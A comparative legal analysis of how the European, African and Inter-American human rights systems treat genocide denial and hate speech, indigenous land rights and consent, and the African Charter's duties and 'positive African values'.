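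Local history mattered a good deal. Switzerland had no direct link to the events of 1915, about ninety years had passed, and the country showed no sign of serious tension between Turks and Armenians. To explain why Holocaust denial was different, the majority relied less on the certainty of the facts, which had been central in *Garaudy*, than on the history of the countries concerned. The earlier cases came from Austria, Belgium, France and Germany, where the Court presumes that denying the Holocaust expresses antisemitism and hostility to democracy. The Court also thinks that states that experienced Nazi rule may have a special moral responsibility to distance themselves from those crimes.

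The European Court of Human Rights said it had no authority to rule on whether the massacres of Armenians were genocide. The seven dissenting judges considered it self-evident that the massacres were genocide. They objected that the majority's reasoning might leave people in Europe almost free to deny the genocides in Rwanda and Cambodia. Because the majority had given weight to the passage of time, they also asked whether Holocaust denial would become acceptable in twenty or thirty years.

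Judge Angelika Nußberger voted for Perinçek but agreed with part of this criticism. She thought any society could choose to protect the memory of a distant genocide. She faulted Switzerland because its law did not make clear which historical events it covered.

The dissenters are right that geography is a poor guide to danger, because members of a diaspora can face hatred far from where the crime took place. But the majority asked for evidence that the speaker was promoting hatred, which is reasonable to require before convicting someone, and did not create a general right to deny distant genocides. It is harder to justify requiring no such evidence for Holocaust denial. The International Federation for Human Rights, a campaign group that intervened in the case, suggested asking in every case whether the speaker intended to incite hatred or discrimination. That would treat all genocides alike,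 but prosecutors would have to prove the antisemitism that the Court now presumes.

### Ingabire and the Rwandan genocide

Victoire Ingabire Umuhoza, a Rwandan opposition leader, returned home in 2010 after nearly seventeen years abroad. At the Kigali Genocide Memorial, she said that the site honoured the Tutsi victims of genocide but not the Hutu victims of "crimes against humanity and war crimes", and that Hutus were asking when their time would come. On other occasions, she accused a "small clique" of dominating political power and criticised the courts that had tried genocide suspects.

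The High Court sentenced her to eight years in prison in 2012. The Supreme Court raised the sentence to fifteen years in 2013, finding her guilty of downplaying the genocide, spreading rumours to incite the population, and conspiring against the government through terrorism or other violent means. The conspiracy conviction concerned more than speech. Rwanda withdrew individuals' direct access to the African Court while her case was pending there, but the judges held that the withdrawal did not affect her case.

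*Umuhoza v Rwanda* (2017), decided by the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, depended partly on what Umuhoza had actually said. The words above come from the judgment of Rwanda's High Court. In the Supreme Court's version, she had spoken of "another side of genocide: the one committed against the Hutu". The difference was crucial because Rwandan law treats the claim that there were two genocides as a form of denial. The African Court gave her the benefit of the doubt and relied on the High Court's version, which was close to her own.

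The African Court's judges gave considerable weight to Rwanda's history. They considered laws against denying or minimising the genocide entirely legitimate, and accepted that Rwanda's laws were clear enough despite some broad wording. They also said that statements that deny or minimise the genocide, or unequivocally imply as much, fall outside the legitimate exercise of free expression. This resembles the use of Article 17 of the European Convention, although the African Charter has no such clause.

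But Ingabire had expressly acknowledged the genocide against the Tutsi, and the judges found nothing in her words that denied or belittled it. Her attacks on the government were criticism that officials in a democracy must tolerate, and there was no evidence that her remarks had caused unrest. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights therefore held that convicting her for these statements was unnecessary and the punishment disproportionate. It declined to annul the convictions or order her release.

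The finding on punishment gives less guidance for later cases. The judges did not work out how much of the fifteen-year sentence was for speech and how much was for the alleged conspiracy, so it is unclear what punishment they might have accepted if she had denied the genocide. Namwase, who has studied the case, points to a tension between the Court's liberal standard for speech and Rwanda's state-led approach to dialogue and social cohesion.

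### Do the genocide cases conflict?

The European Court's ruling in *Perinçek* and the African Court's ruling in *Ingabire* are largely compatible. Both courts asked whether the conviction was necessary and proportionate, and both ruled for the speaker. Local history counted for little in *Perinçek* because Switzerland had no direct connection with the massacres. Rwanda's history counted for much more in *Ingabire*, but Ingabire had not denied the genocide. If she had denied the genocide of the Tutsi at the memorial, the African Court would probably have accepted a conviction, as the European Court accepts convictions for Holocaust denial in Germany.

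The courts' reasoning still differs. The African Court's remark about denial does not require evidence of hatred, a recent event or a link between the country and the crime. Taken literally, it would let Kenya or Senegal punish someone for denying the Rwandan genocide without showing any local danger. The European majority would look more closely at the speaker's purpose and the situation in the country. However, the African Court did not need the remark to decide Ingabire's case, and its judges were thinking of countries with their own history of genocide.

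The courts also treated implied meanings differently. The German judges found that Pastörs had denied the Holocaust through his choice of words and sentence structure, and the European Court agreed. The African Court accepted that context can change the meaning of words, but warned against severe penalties that rest on context alone when the words are clear. Pastörs's references to lies and "projections" were much stronger evidence of an implied denial than anything in Ingabire's speech, so the courts may have differed mainly because the facts did. A case about a more ambiguous speech at a genocide memorial would test whether they also disagree on the law.

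### Ordinary hate speech and other people's comments

In hate speech cases, the European Court looks at whether there was political or social tension, whether the words called for or justified violence, hatred or intolerance, and how likely they were to cause harm. States may punish speech even if it doesn't call for violence. In *Vejdeland v. Sweden* (2012), the Court allowed Sweden to punish people who had left homophobic leaflets in school lockers, partly because the pupils were at an impressionable age and could not avoid receiving them.

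*Sanchez v. France* (2023) extended this approach to someone who had not written the offending comments. In October 2011 Julien Sanchez, a National Front candidate in Nîmes, mocked a political rival on his public Facebook page. Two other people posted comments associating Muslims with drug dealing and prostitution in the city. The rival's partner complained to the authorities. One commenter soon deleted his post, and Sanchez asked visitors to be careful about what they wrote but left the remaining comments up. French courts convicted both commenters and Sanchez of inciting hatred, and an appeal court set his fine at €3,000.

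The Grand Chamber upheld Sanchez's conviction by thirteen votes to four. It considered the comments hate speech, especially in the context of an election campaign. Sanchez had chosen to make his page public, he was a politician with experience of online communication, and there were only about fifteen comments, so he could have checked them. The judges also thought that those who write comments and those who provide the space for them could share responsibility.

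The judgment does not make every account holder responsible for every comment. The Court indicated that a politician has greater responsibilities than a little-known private person, and it might have reached a different result if thousands of comments had appeared overnight. Politicians may still delete lawful but heated comments to protect themselves, which would remove speech that the Court normally protects most strongly.

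### Does the American Convention require a link to violence?

The comments on Sanchez's page did not call for violence. If they had appeared on a candidate's page in Peru, Article 13(5) of the American Convention probably would not have required the state to punish anyone. The Inter-American Commission's Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression has generally read the clause as concerned with incitement to violence. In a 2009 account of the region's legal framework, the rapporteur's office called for strong evidence that the speaker meant to promote lawless violence and was capable of creating a real risk of harm.

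The English and Spanish versions of the clause leave room for argument about which actions it covers. The English text refers to "lawless violence" and "any other similar action", while the Spanish refers to violence "o cualquier otra acción ilegal similar" (or any other similar illegal action). Illegal discrimination against a group could be similar enough on a broad reading, but a narrow reading requires the action to resemble violence, since otherwise the word "similar" would add little. The narrow reading seems better, particularly because the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights expressly mentions incitement to discrimination and hostility, and the American clause does not.

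The versions also differ on what the state must do. In English the speech is an offence "punishable by law", which suggests a penalty after publication. The Spanish "estará prohibida por la ley" (shall be prohibited by law) might also allow a ban in advance. But the Inter-American Court's ruling on Chile's film ban tends to support the English version, because it allowed no further exception to the rule against prior censorship.

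Even if read narrowly, Article 13(5) may set only the minimum that states must punish. A state could argue that Article 13(2) also lets it penalise speech that harms the rights of others without inciting violence. Someone convicted under such a law would answer that the specific clause on hatred would have little point if states could avoid its limits by relying on the general one.

The Inter-American Court has not settled when a state may punish a private person for hate speech or genocide denial, and it is not known to have decided a case about either. Its closest rulings concern hostile speech by officials. In *Ríos v. Venezuela* and *Perozo v. Venezuela* (2009), it held that statements by senior officials had increased the danger to journalists from two television channels, whom the state had a duty to protect.

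African standards on ordinary hate speech are broader than the American clause. The African Commission's 2019 Declaration also covers incitement to discrimination and hostility, but under it, states should use criminal law only as a last resort and for the most severe cases. As far as is known, the African Court has not yet applied that standard to a hate speech conviction.

### When a state must act against hate speech

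The European Court sometimes requires states to protect the targets of hate speech. In *Behar and Gutman v. Bulgaria* (2021), it ruled for two Jewish applicants after Bulgarian courts had rejected their civil claim over a politician's antisemitic statements, which included Holocaust denial. In *Minasyan and Others v. Armenia* (2025), it ruled for activists after Armenian courts had dismissed their claims against a newspaper that put them on a "blacklist" of enemies of the nation for supporting LGBT rights. No comparable ruling by the Inter-American or African Court from 2025 or 2026 is known.

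These cases could lead to a conflict between the European and Inter-American Courts. If the Inter-American Court held that a state may act against hateful speech only when it incites violence, it would forbid measures that the European Court can require. This is still fairly unlikely, because the applicants in both European cases had brought civil claims, and Article 13(2) of the American Convention allows civil liability to protect people's rights and reputations. The Inter-American Court could therefore limit criminal punishment to incitement to violence and still let the targets of hate speech sue.

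## Indigenous land and consent

The African and Inter-American bodies largely agree on indigenous land. Both hold that a community can own land because it has long lived there, even without a title from the state, and that some projects on that land need the community's agreement. The European Court has recognised neither right. The systems divide differently on same-sex couples, where the European and Inter-American Courts both require some form of recognition and the African bodies have not ruled.

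The cases use three ideas that are easy to confuse:

- **Collective property** means that a community owns land as a group. Its members use the land under their own customs.
- **Consultation** obliges the state to inform the community before deciding on a project, and to try in good faith to reach an agreement. If the talks fail, the state may still go ahead.
- **Free, prior and informed consent** gives the community the power to refuse. If it does, the state may not go ahead.

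The main international texts do not draw a clear line between consultation and consent. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a 1989 treaty with mostly Latin American parties, requires consultation that aims at "agreement or consent". The UN's 2007 declaration on indigenous peoples calls on states to consult in order to obtain consent. Neither sets a general rule for what happens if the community says no. Convention 169 requires more than a single hearing because its duty to consult goes together with a principle of participation, as *Rights to Lands Participation and Consultation of Indigenous Peoples* (2022) explains.

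### How an individual right came to cover communal land

The Awas Tingni are a Mayagna community in the forests of Nicaragua's Atlantic coast. In 1996 the government gave a company a 30-year licence to log about 62,000 hectares there without the community's agreement. Nicaragua's constitution recognised communal land, but the country had no working procedure for marking it out and issuing titles.

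Article 21 of the American Convention protects everyone's right to "the use and enjoyment of his property", which looks like a right for individuals. In *Case of the Mayagna (Sumo) Awas Tingni Community v. Nicaragua* (2001), the Inter-American Court extended it to the community's land as follows:

1. The drafters had replaced the words "private property" with "his property", so the text does not limit the right to private ownership.
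2. Terms in a human rights treaty have a meaning of their own, which does not depend on national definitions and can develop over time.
3. Article 29(b) forbids reading the Convention in a way that restricts rights recognised in national law, and Nicaraguan law recognised communal property.
4. Among indigenous peoples, land belongs to the group and is the basis of its culture, spiritual life and survival. Article 21 therefore protects communal ownership.
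5. Under the community's customs, possession of the land is enough to establish ownership. The state must recognise that ownership, mark the boundaries and issue a title.

The Court ordered Nicaragua to do this within 15 months, but the community did not receive its title until December 2008, more than seven years after the order. The third step made the argument easier than it would be in a country whose law rejected communal ownership, where the government could say there was no national right to preserve.

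### The Saramaka test

The Saramaka of Suriname are descendants of Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the interior, where they live by their own customs. Suriname's law did not recognise their communal ownership of the land, and the state had licensed companies to log and mine it.

In *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court treated the Saramaka as a tribal people with the same land rights as an indigenous one, although their ancestors came from Africa. Suriname had not ratified Convention 169, so the Court relied instead on the two main UN human rights covenants, which Suriname had ratified. These recognise peoples' rights over their natural resources and minorities' rights to their culture.

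Restrictions on property under Article 21 must pass the Court's usual test of necessity and proportionality. The Court added that they must not endanger the Saramaka's survival as a people, and it set out safeguards for any plan to develop their land or extract resources from it:

1. **Participation.** The state must consult the community from the early stages, through its own customs and representatives.
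2. **Benefit-sharing.** The community must receive a reasonable share of what the project earns. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights later clarified that the state must settle who benefits together with the Saramaka and may not decide alone.
3. **Prior impact assessment.** Independent experts must assess the environmental and social effects, under state supervision, before the state grants a concession.
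4. **Consent.** For a large-scale project with a major impact on the territory, the state must also obtain free, prior and informed consent.

The first three safeguards apply to gold concessions as well as timber concessions, because mining can damage the forests and rivers the Saramaka depend on. The Court did not treat gold itself as part of the property they needed to survive, since they had not traditionally depended on it.

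The test's weak point is its threshold for consent. In 2008 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights referred to large projects that could affect the "integrity" of the people's lands and resources, which is a rather vague standard. The state initially classifies each project, so it has an incentive to call a project small or split it into parts. Impact assessments can limit this if they count the combined effect of existing and planned projects.

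Governments object that requiring consent lets a small community block a project that would benefit the whole country. They can point out that Article 21 expressly lets the law subordinate property to the interest of society, and that ordinary landowners usually cannot stop a lawful expropriation. The best answer is that a territory on which a people's culture depends, unlike most owners' land, cannot be replaced with money. This argument supports a power to refuse projects that threaten the people's survival, but not a power to refuse every road or test drill. James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur on indigenous peoples, argued against reducing the debate to whether communities have a veto. But where a state must obtain consent, a community can stop a project by refusing, whether or not that power is called a veto.

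The judgment had changed little in practice a decade later. *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting*, by the Dutch environmental organisation Both ENDS, reports that Suriname was neither seeking consent nor carrying out impact assessments, although the ruling had made tribal peoples' rights better known.

### Oil, cattle and peoples who avoid contact

In *Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the Inter-American Court applied the duty to consult to oil exploration. Ecuador had let an Argentine company search for oil on the land of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku without consulting them, and the company left more than 1,400 kilograms of explosives there. The Court found violations of communal property and cultural identity, and held that the explosives had put lives at grave risk. It also held that the state must carry out consultation itself rather than delegate it to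 the company, which has an interest in the outcome. Because Ecuador had not consulted the Sarayaku at all, the judgment did not depend on whether the project needed their consent.

*Lhaka Honhat v. Argentina* (2020) concerned 132 indigenous communities in Salta province who shared their land with settlers. The settlers' cattle and fences had damaged the forest and the communities' food and water supplies. The Court ordered Argentina to give the communities a single title to 400,000 hectares within six years and to move the settlers, preferably by agreement. It also found violations of the rights to a healthy environment, food, water and cultural identity, which it derived from the Convention's general clause on economic, social and cultural rights. The judges split three to three on these violations, and the president's casting vote decided the matter.

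Consultation is impossible when a people refuses all contact. The Tagaeri and Taromenane live in isolation in Ecuador's Amazon, in and around a zone where the law has prohibited extraction since 1999. International IDEA's *Ecuador declared responsible for rights violations against Indigenous Peoples in voluntary isolation* (2025) reports that the zone was demarcated late and inaccurately, and that there were drilling sites in prohibited areas. Outsiders also killed members of these peoples in several attacks.

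The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025), in a judgment published in March 2025, examined the specific rights of isolated peoples for the first time and reaffirmed the principle of non-contact. It held Ecuador responsible for violating the rights of these peoples and of two girls taken from them. According to Mongabay's *Ecuador must improve conditions for uncontacted Indigenous communities, human rights court rules* (2025), Ecuador must enlarge the protected areas and monitor threats better. Inside Climate News' *Landmark Ruling on Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples' Rights Strikes at Oil Industry* adds that new or renewed oil operations must not affect isolated peoples. In effect, their isolation counts as a refusal of consent, and the state has to keep projects away from them.

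### Peoples' rights in the African Charter

The African Charter expressly gives rights to groups. Articles 19 to 24 recognise that all peoples are equal and have rights to existence and self-determination, to their wealth and natural resources, to development, to peace and to a satisfactory environment. The Charter does not define a "people", but the African Commission and the African Court accept that the word can mean a community within a state as well as a state's whole population. Article 14 guarantees the right to property, without specifying that the owner must be an individual.

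From 1973 Kenya removed the Endorois, a herding people, from their land around Lake Bogoria to create a game reserve. In *Endorois v. Kenya* (2010), the African Commission found violations of their rights to property, religion, culture, natural resources and development. It borrowed the *Saramaka* rule that projects with a major impact require consent, and recommended that Kenya return the land and pay compensation. It also held that development must increase people's choices, so a government cannot justify removing a community by tourism income alone.

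The Commission reached a similar result in a decision it published in 2024 on the Batwa, a forest people whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had expelled in the 1970s from what is now Kahuzi-Biega National Park. It recommended that the state return the land under collective title, compensate the Batwa and apologise. In both cases, the Commission rejected the government's argument that conservation justified expelling the people who lived there.

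### The Ogiek judgments

The Ogiek live mainly by hunting, gathering and beekeeping in Kenya's Mau Forest. Their case began in October 2009, when the government gave them 14 days to leave the forest, and the African Commission referred it to the African Court in 2012. The Court put their number at about 20,000, but Claridge (2026), who was their lead counsel for much of the case, cites a 2019 census figure of about 52,000 in *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority*.

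In May 2017 the African Court found that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights to property, non-discrimination, religion, culture, natural resources and development. Kenya said it had evicted the Ogiek to protect the forest, but the judges saw no evidence that the Ogiek had caused its decline. The government later argued that the ruling required it only to give the Ogiek access to the forest. The Court rejected this in its reparations judgment and ordered Kenya to return the land under collective title (African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, 2022).

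In December 2025 the Court reviewed what Kenya had done. The review, which Claridge describes as the Court's first compliance decision, found that Kenya had fully carried out none of the main orders:

| Order of June 2022 | Time allowed | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 57.85 million shillings for material loss and 100 million for moral harm (about $1.3 million in total), and set up a community fund to hold the money | One year | No payment and no fund |
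| Mark out the ancestral land with the Ogiek and give them collective title | Two years | Task forces, but no titles and no realistic timetable |
| Open talks on existing leases and concessions | No fixed period | Not begun |
| Recognise the Ogiek as an indigenous people | No fixed period | A separate entry in the 2019 census, which the Court considered insufficient |
| Consult the Ogiek and respect their right to consent | No fixed period | Some meetings, but below the required standard |
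| Publish the judgments | Six months | Not done |
| Report to the Court | One year | Nearly two years late |

Kenya argued that carrying out such judgments usually takes eight to eleven years. It also cited conflicting national law, including a May 2024 ruling by a court in Nakuru that the Mau was a public forest and that the Ogiek's claim had no merit. The African Court replied that national law cannot excuse a breach of international obligations. It told Kenya to comply immediately and report again within six months.

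The Ogiek had also asked for an interim order against further evictions after forest guards burned homes at Sasimwani in late 2023. ESCR-Net's *Ogiek case* reports around 700 people evicted, while Ogiek Peoples’ Development Program, Land is Life and MADRE's *Joint Submission to the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women* (2026) refers to more than 700 families. The African Court on Human and Peoples’ Rights (2025) accepted that the allegations were grave but declined to make the order, reasoning that full compliance would already prevent the harm. This reasoning is logically sound but does little to help families facing eviction while Kenya fails to comply.

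Progress in 2026 was limited. Kenya's new report was still pending when Claridge wrote. In June, *Nine years after historic court win, Ogiek are still fighting* (Mbenywe, 2026) found that the government had not published the judgments. In September, the land still had no collective title. Late in the year, Kenya's National Treasury (2026) published draft regulations for the community fund for comment. These are a step towards paying the compensation, but they do not return any land.

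The orders also leave some doubt about when consent is required. Kenya must respect the Ogiek's right to effective consultation "and/or" their right to give or withhold consent, but the judgment does not clearly separate projects that need consent from those that need only consultation. The *Saramaka* order is slightly clearer because it requires consent "when necessary" and the judgment explains when that is.

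### Who is indigenous in Africa?

Many African governments argue that all Africans are indigenous to the continent. In the Americas, "indigenous" distinguishes the first inhabitants from the descendants of European settlers, but most African communities were already in Africa before colonial rule. Governments also worry that special rights for some ethnic groups could encourage rivalry or secession.

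To decide whether a group is indigenous, the African Commission looks at whether it identifies itself as indigenous, depends on a particular territory for its way of life, and has been marginalised because that way of life differs from the dominant one. In the Commission's view, the term does not depend on who arrived first in Africa. In the Ogiek case, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights (2017) noted that no universally accepted definition exists and drew on the Commission's work. It considered the group's early occupation of a specific territory, distinct culture, self-identification and recognition by others, and experience of exclusion.

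These criteria answer the objection fairly well, because they identify a particular kind of disadvantage and do not rank ethnic groups by ancestry. They are harder to apply when several communities have long histories in the same forest, or when a group's way of life has changed. Kenya argued that the Endorois were part of a larger ethnic group, and in 2025 it described the Ogiek as a community with "different views, different visions". A community can disagree internally and still be a people, but disagreement makes it harder to know who can consent on its behalf.

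A group may not always need to be indigenous to claim natural resources under the African Charter, which gives its rights to "all peoples". In 2001 the African Commission found, without relying on indigenous status, that Nigeria had violated the Ogoni people's right to natural resources in the oil-producing Niger Delta. It is less certain that a community could also win ancestral title without relying on that status.

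### What the Inughuit and the Sami lost in Europe

In May 1953 Denmark moved the Inughuit of Uummannaq, in north-west Greenland, so that an American air base could expand. The families had only a few days to leave. In 1999 a Danish court held that the removal was unlawful and awarded the community 500,000 kroner, plus smaller sums to individuals, but did not return the land. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2003.

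In *Hingitaq 53 v. Denmark* (2006), the European Court declared the Inughuit community's complaint inadmissible. It treated the removal as a single act completed before the Convention's property clause bound Denmark in 1954, not as a violation that continued for as long as the community could not return. It also considered the Danish compensation adequate. The community therefore received nothing beyond what it had already won in Denmark.

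*Handölsdalen Sami Village v. Sweden* (2010) concerned four Sami reindeer-herding communities. In 1990 hundreds of private landowners asked a Swedish court to declare that the communities had no right to graze reindeer on their land in winter without a contract. The communities had to prove long use of each area, which is difficult for herders who leave few written records or permanent buildings, and they lost. The European Court first rejected their property complaint because they had no established right under Swedish law. In 2010 it also rejected their complaint that heavy legal costs had denied them effective access to a court. It ruled in their favor only on the length of the Swedish proceedings, which had lasted more than thirteen years. Judge Ineta Ziemele dissented on access to court, arguing that the majority had not properly considered how hard it is for an indigenous people to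 prove such a claim.

The European Court is not known to have ruled in favour of a Sami land claim since then. The Sami have done better in national courts. In 2020 Sweden's Supreme Court recognised the Girjas community's exclusive right to control small-game hunting and fishing in its area, based on use since time immemorial. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that licences for two wind farms at Fosen were invalid because they violated herders' right to their culture under the UN's covenant on civil and political rights. The European Convention has no equivalent right for members of minorities.

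### Why the European Convention gives less

The European Convention has no peoples' rights, so a community cannot claim a collective right to its resources or development. It has to present its loss as interference with a right the Convention protects, such as property, private life or a fair trial. This does not fully explain why the European and Inter-American systems differ, since the American Convention has no peoples' rights either. The European property clause also protects "every natural or legal person", which allowed the Sami villages to apply in their own names.

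The more important difference is how each court decides who owns land. The Inter-American Court accepts a community's customs as a source of title, even if national law does not. The European Court protects existing possessions and legitimate expectations, and usually relies on national law to decide whether an applicant has either. A state can therefore defeat a claim by relying on its own failure to recognise indigenous title. The disagreement is about interpretation, so the European Court could adopt the Inter-American approach without a treaty amendment.

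The European position can reasonably be defended because the Swedish landowners had property rights too, and a court that created new titles from historical use would take something from them. One way to handle this is to make the state responsible for settling the conflict, as in *Lhaka Honhat*, but that is costly and requires an international court to supervise land reform for years.

### One mine in three systems

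Suppose a people has herded animals on a plateau for centuries but has no legal title to it. The government licenses an open-pit copper mine that would destroy a third of the winter pasture. The company promises jobs and royalties, but the herders refuse to consent.

In the Americas, the government has broken the *Saramaka* rules if it granted the licence before assessing the impact and consulting the herders. It must also recognise their title to the land. Losing a third of the winter pasture would probably count as a major impact, so their refusal should stop the mine. For a few test drills, the government might only have to consult them.

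The African Commission would probably reach the same result by following *Endorois*, provided the herders could show they were a people with ancestral ties to the plateau. Where the state has already granted licences, the Ogiek judgment requires it to open talks on whether the company may stay in return for rent, royalties or a share of the benefits, according to The Star's *African court calls out Kenya for ignoring ruling on Ogieks rights* (2022). If the talks fail, the state must compensate the company and return the land, or agree on compensation with the community. To reach the African Court, the herders would probably need a referral from the Commission, as the Ogiek did.

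In Europe, the herders would first have to show that national law gave them a grazing right. If they could, the European Court would ask whether the state had struck a fair balance between their interests and the public's, and compensation would often be enough to meet that test. Otherwise, they could still argue that the mine interfered with their way of life under Article 8. Residents of Horno, a German village with a Sorbian minority, made this argument in *Noack v. Germany* (2000) when the authorities planned to clear the village for a coal mine. The Court accepted that a minority's way of life can deserve protection, but rejected the complaint because German institutions had weighed the interests carefully and arranged to resettle the villagers together.

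## Duties and "positive African values" in the African Charter

African governments sometimes defend restrictions on rights by appealing to African values, and they can cite parts of the African Charter when they do. Besides rights, the Charter lists duties that people owe to their families, society and the state, including a duty to preserve "positive African cultural values". It does not define these values or specify what should happen when a duty conflicts with a right.

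### What the duties are

Two of the relevant provisions bind the state. Article 17(3) requires it to promote and protect "morals and traditional values recognized by the community". Article 18 requires it to assist the family, which the Charter calls the custodian of those values, but also to eliminate all discrimination against women and protect the rights of women and children.

Articles 27 to 29 set out the duties of individuals. Article 27(1) establishes duties to family, society, the state, other legally recognised communities and the international community. Article 27(2) requires people to exercise their rights with due regard to "the rights of others, collective security, morality and common interest". Article 28 requires them to respect others without discrimination and to promote tolerance.

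Article 29 adds eight specific duties. The seventh is to preserve and strengthen positive African cultural values in dealings with other people, "in the spirit of tolerance, dialogue and consultation".

Much of this resembles older texts from the Americas:

| | African Charter (1981) | American Declaration (1948) | American Convention (1969) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Respect parents at all times and maintain them in need | Honour parents always and support them in need; protect and educate one's children | Responsibilities to family, with no details |
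| Country | Serve the nation, pay taxes, strengthen national solidarity, not compromise state security | Obey the law, vote, pay taxes, give civil and military service | Responsibilities to the community and mankind, with no details |
| Culture | Preserve positive African cultural values | Preserve, practise and foster culture (in the preamble) | Nothing |
| General limits on rights | Rights of others, collective security, morality, common interest | Rights of others, security of all, general welfare, advancement of democracy | Rights of others, security of all, general welfare in a democratic society |

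The African Charter is unusual in setting out individual duties at this length in a binding treaty. The American Declaration also lists duties, but OAS members did not adopt it as a treaty. The European Convention has no list of duties, although Article 10 attaches "duties and responsibilities" to freedom of expression.

Article 32 of the American Convention sets out both individuals' responsibilities and the general limits on their rights. In its 1985 advisory opinion on Costa Rica's rule requiring journalists to belong to a professional association, the Inter-American Court held that a state may not invoke one of those limits, the general welfare, to deny a right or deprive it of its real content.

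### Can a duty limit a right?

Suppose a woman publishes a novel about her violent father, and the government bans it because Article 29 requires people to respect their parents. Whether the ban is lawful depends on how one reads the duties:

1. **Duties limit rights on their own.** This assumes that duties and rights have equal rank, and that a duty with no legal effect would be pointless. The government would only have to show that the novel was disrespectful.
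2. **Duties are moral guidance.** This assumes that a duty to respect one's parents "at all times" is too vague to enforce. The African Commission also hears complaints only against states, so nobody could bring one against the daughter. Article 29 would give the government no basis for the ban.
3. **Duties limit rights only through Article 27(2).** This assumes that the permitted reasons for limiting rights are all in that clause. The government would have to show that the ban was necessary to protect, for example, the father's rights or public morality.

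The African Commission relied on Article 27(2) in *Media Rights Agenda v. Nigeria* (1998). After annulling the June 1993 election, Nigeria's military government banned about ten newspapers by decree and sealed their premises. In January 1994, armed police seized 50,000 copies of the magazine *TELL*, which carried an article criticising the government.

The Commission refused to let national law override the Charter. It held that Article 27(2) contains the "only legitimate reasons" for limiting Charter rights. A limit must also be strictly proportionate and "absolutely necessary", and must never make the right illusory. Nigeria offered no evidence that its bans met this test, and anyone the newspapers defamed could have sued for libel.

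Nigeria had not relied on the duties in Article 29, and the Commission did not discuss them. But if Article 27(2) contains the only grounds for limiting rights, Article 29 cannot supply others. The Charter's wording supports this reading, because Article 10(2) makes the freedom not to join an association expressly subject to the duty of solidarity in Article 29. The drafters would hardly have needed to say so if every duty automatically limited rights.

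"Morality" and "common interest" are still broad terms, and a government can try to use them to bring in traditional values. Article 9 does not list legitimate aims for limiting expression, and Abrusci and da Cunha Mota (2026), in *Borrowing, rephrasing, or inventing*, examine how the African bodies have supplied them. The Commission's 2019 Declaration on free expression leaves public morals out of its list of aims. States can still cite morality to restrict other rights, but they must show why the restriction is necessary.

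### Mutua's defence and the risk of abuse

The legal scholar Makau Mutua is the best-known defender of the Charter's duties. His article *The Banjul Charter and the African Cultural Fingerprint* (1995) ("Banjul Charter" is another name for the African Charter) evaluates the treaty's language of duty. In a later chapter, *The Banjul Charter* (2002), he looks for a system of rights that Africans could regard as legitimate. He argues that African ideas about society and morality would enrich human rights law and make it more acceptable on the continent. A treaty that described people only as having rights against the state might well seem foreign to people who see themselves first as members of a family or community.

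The difficulty is how much weight the community should have. *African Values, Human Rights and Group Rights* points out that communitarian thought gives society some priority over the individual, whereas a human right protects the individual even when society would benefit from ignoring it.

Critics fear that governments will exploit the duties. People owe several of them to the state, whose officials would probably judge whether citizens had fulfilled them. Those officials could treat a critical newspaper as a threat to national solidarity, or tell a woman to stay with a violent husband for the sake of family cohesion. The Nigerian case shows how a government might approach such a power. The government's representative defended decrees that barred courts from reviewing its actions, saying that litigation made it "too cumbersome for the government to do what it wants to do".

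This is a convincing reason not to let duties by themselves limit rights. It is a much weaker objection to Mutua's position, because the Charter can recognise the duties people owe one another without giving the government a new power to punish them. For example, a law requiring adult children to support their elderly parents can reflect Article 29 and still have to pass the test in Article 27(2).

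### Who decides which values are positive?

The word "positive" implies that some traditional values are not worth preserving, so someone has to choose between them. Article 17(3) refers to values "recognized by the community", which suggests that public opinion matters. But members of a community disagree, and the most powerful often speak for the rest. Article 29(7) gives individuals the duty to preserve positive values, to be carried out through dialogue, which fits poorly with a government imposing one version of a culture.

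Article 61 provides a firmer test by requiring the Commission to consider African practices "consistent with international norms" on human and peoples' rights. On that basis, communities and governments may say what their traditions are, but the Commission and the Court must decide whether a practice is compatible with the Charter. Otherwise, a state could avoid almost any obligation by calling its violation a tradition.

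Article 17 of the Maputo Protocol also entitles women to live in a "positive cultural context" and to take part in deciding cultural policy.

### The Coalition of African Lesbians

The Coalition of African Lesbians, a network registered in South Africa, wanted observer status with the African Commission. According to The Conversation's *LGBTQ rights African Union watchdog goes back on its own word*, this status lets an organisation take part in public sessions and make statements there. An organisation also needs it to sue in the African Court.

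The Commission refused the Coalition in 2010, saying that it did not promote or protect any Charter right. *Women's Rights, Gender Inequality and Intersectional Vulnerabilities* calls this justification flawed. The Commission reversed its decision on 25 April 2015. AWID, a feminist organisation, reports that the commissioners from Benin, Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali and South Africa voted in favour. Those from Algeria, Rwanda and Tunisia voted against, and the Ugandan commissioner abstained.

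Within months the African Union's Executive Council, a body of government ministers, asked the Commission to withdraw the status. It told the Commission to consider "fundamental African values, identity and good traditions" and to exclude organisations that tried to impose contrary values.

In November 2015 the Coalition and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights asked the African Court for an advisory opinion on whether the Council had exceeded its power over the Commission's activity reports, which the Charter lets the African Union's political bodies "consider". Ethiopia and Côte d'Ivoire argued that the two organisations had no right to ask.

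The judges unanimously declined to give an opinion in *Request for Advisory Opinion by the Centre for Human Rights* (2017). They accepted that both applicants were African organisations, but held that observer status with the Commission was not recognition by the African Union itself, which the Court's protocol requires. Judge Rafaâ Ben Achour agreed that the Court's hands were "tied", though he considered the legal issues extremely important. The Court did not decide whether the Council had exceeded its powers or whether the Coalition's work was contrary to African values.

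In *Decision on the Report on the Joint Retreat* (2018), the Executive Council gave the Commission until 31 December 2018 to withdraw the Coalition's observer status. It also asked for new observer status criteria that took "African values and traditions" into account. The Commission recorded the withdrawal in the *Final Communiqué* of a session that ended on 8 August. Amnesty International accused the Commission of yielding to political pressure and contradicting the position it had taken earlier that year. In the 2019 *Decision on the Forty-Fifth Activity Report of the African Commission*, the Council asked the Commission to stop all cooperation with the Coalition.

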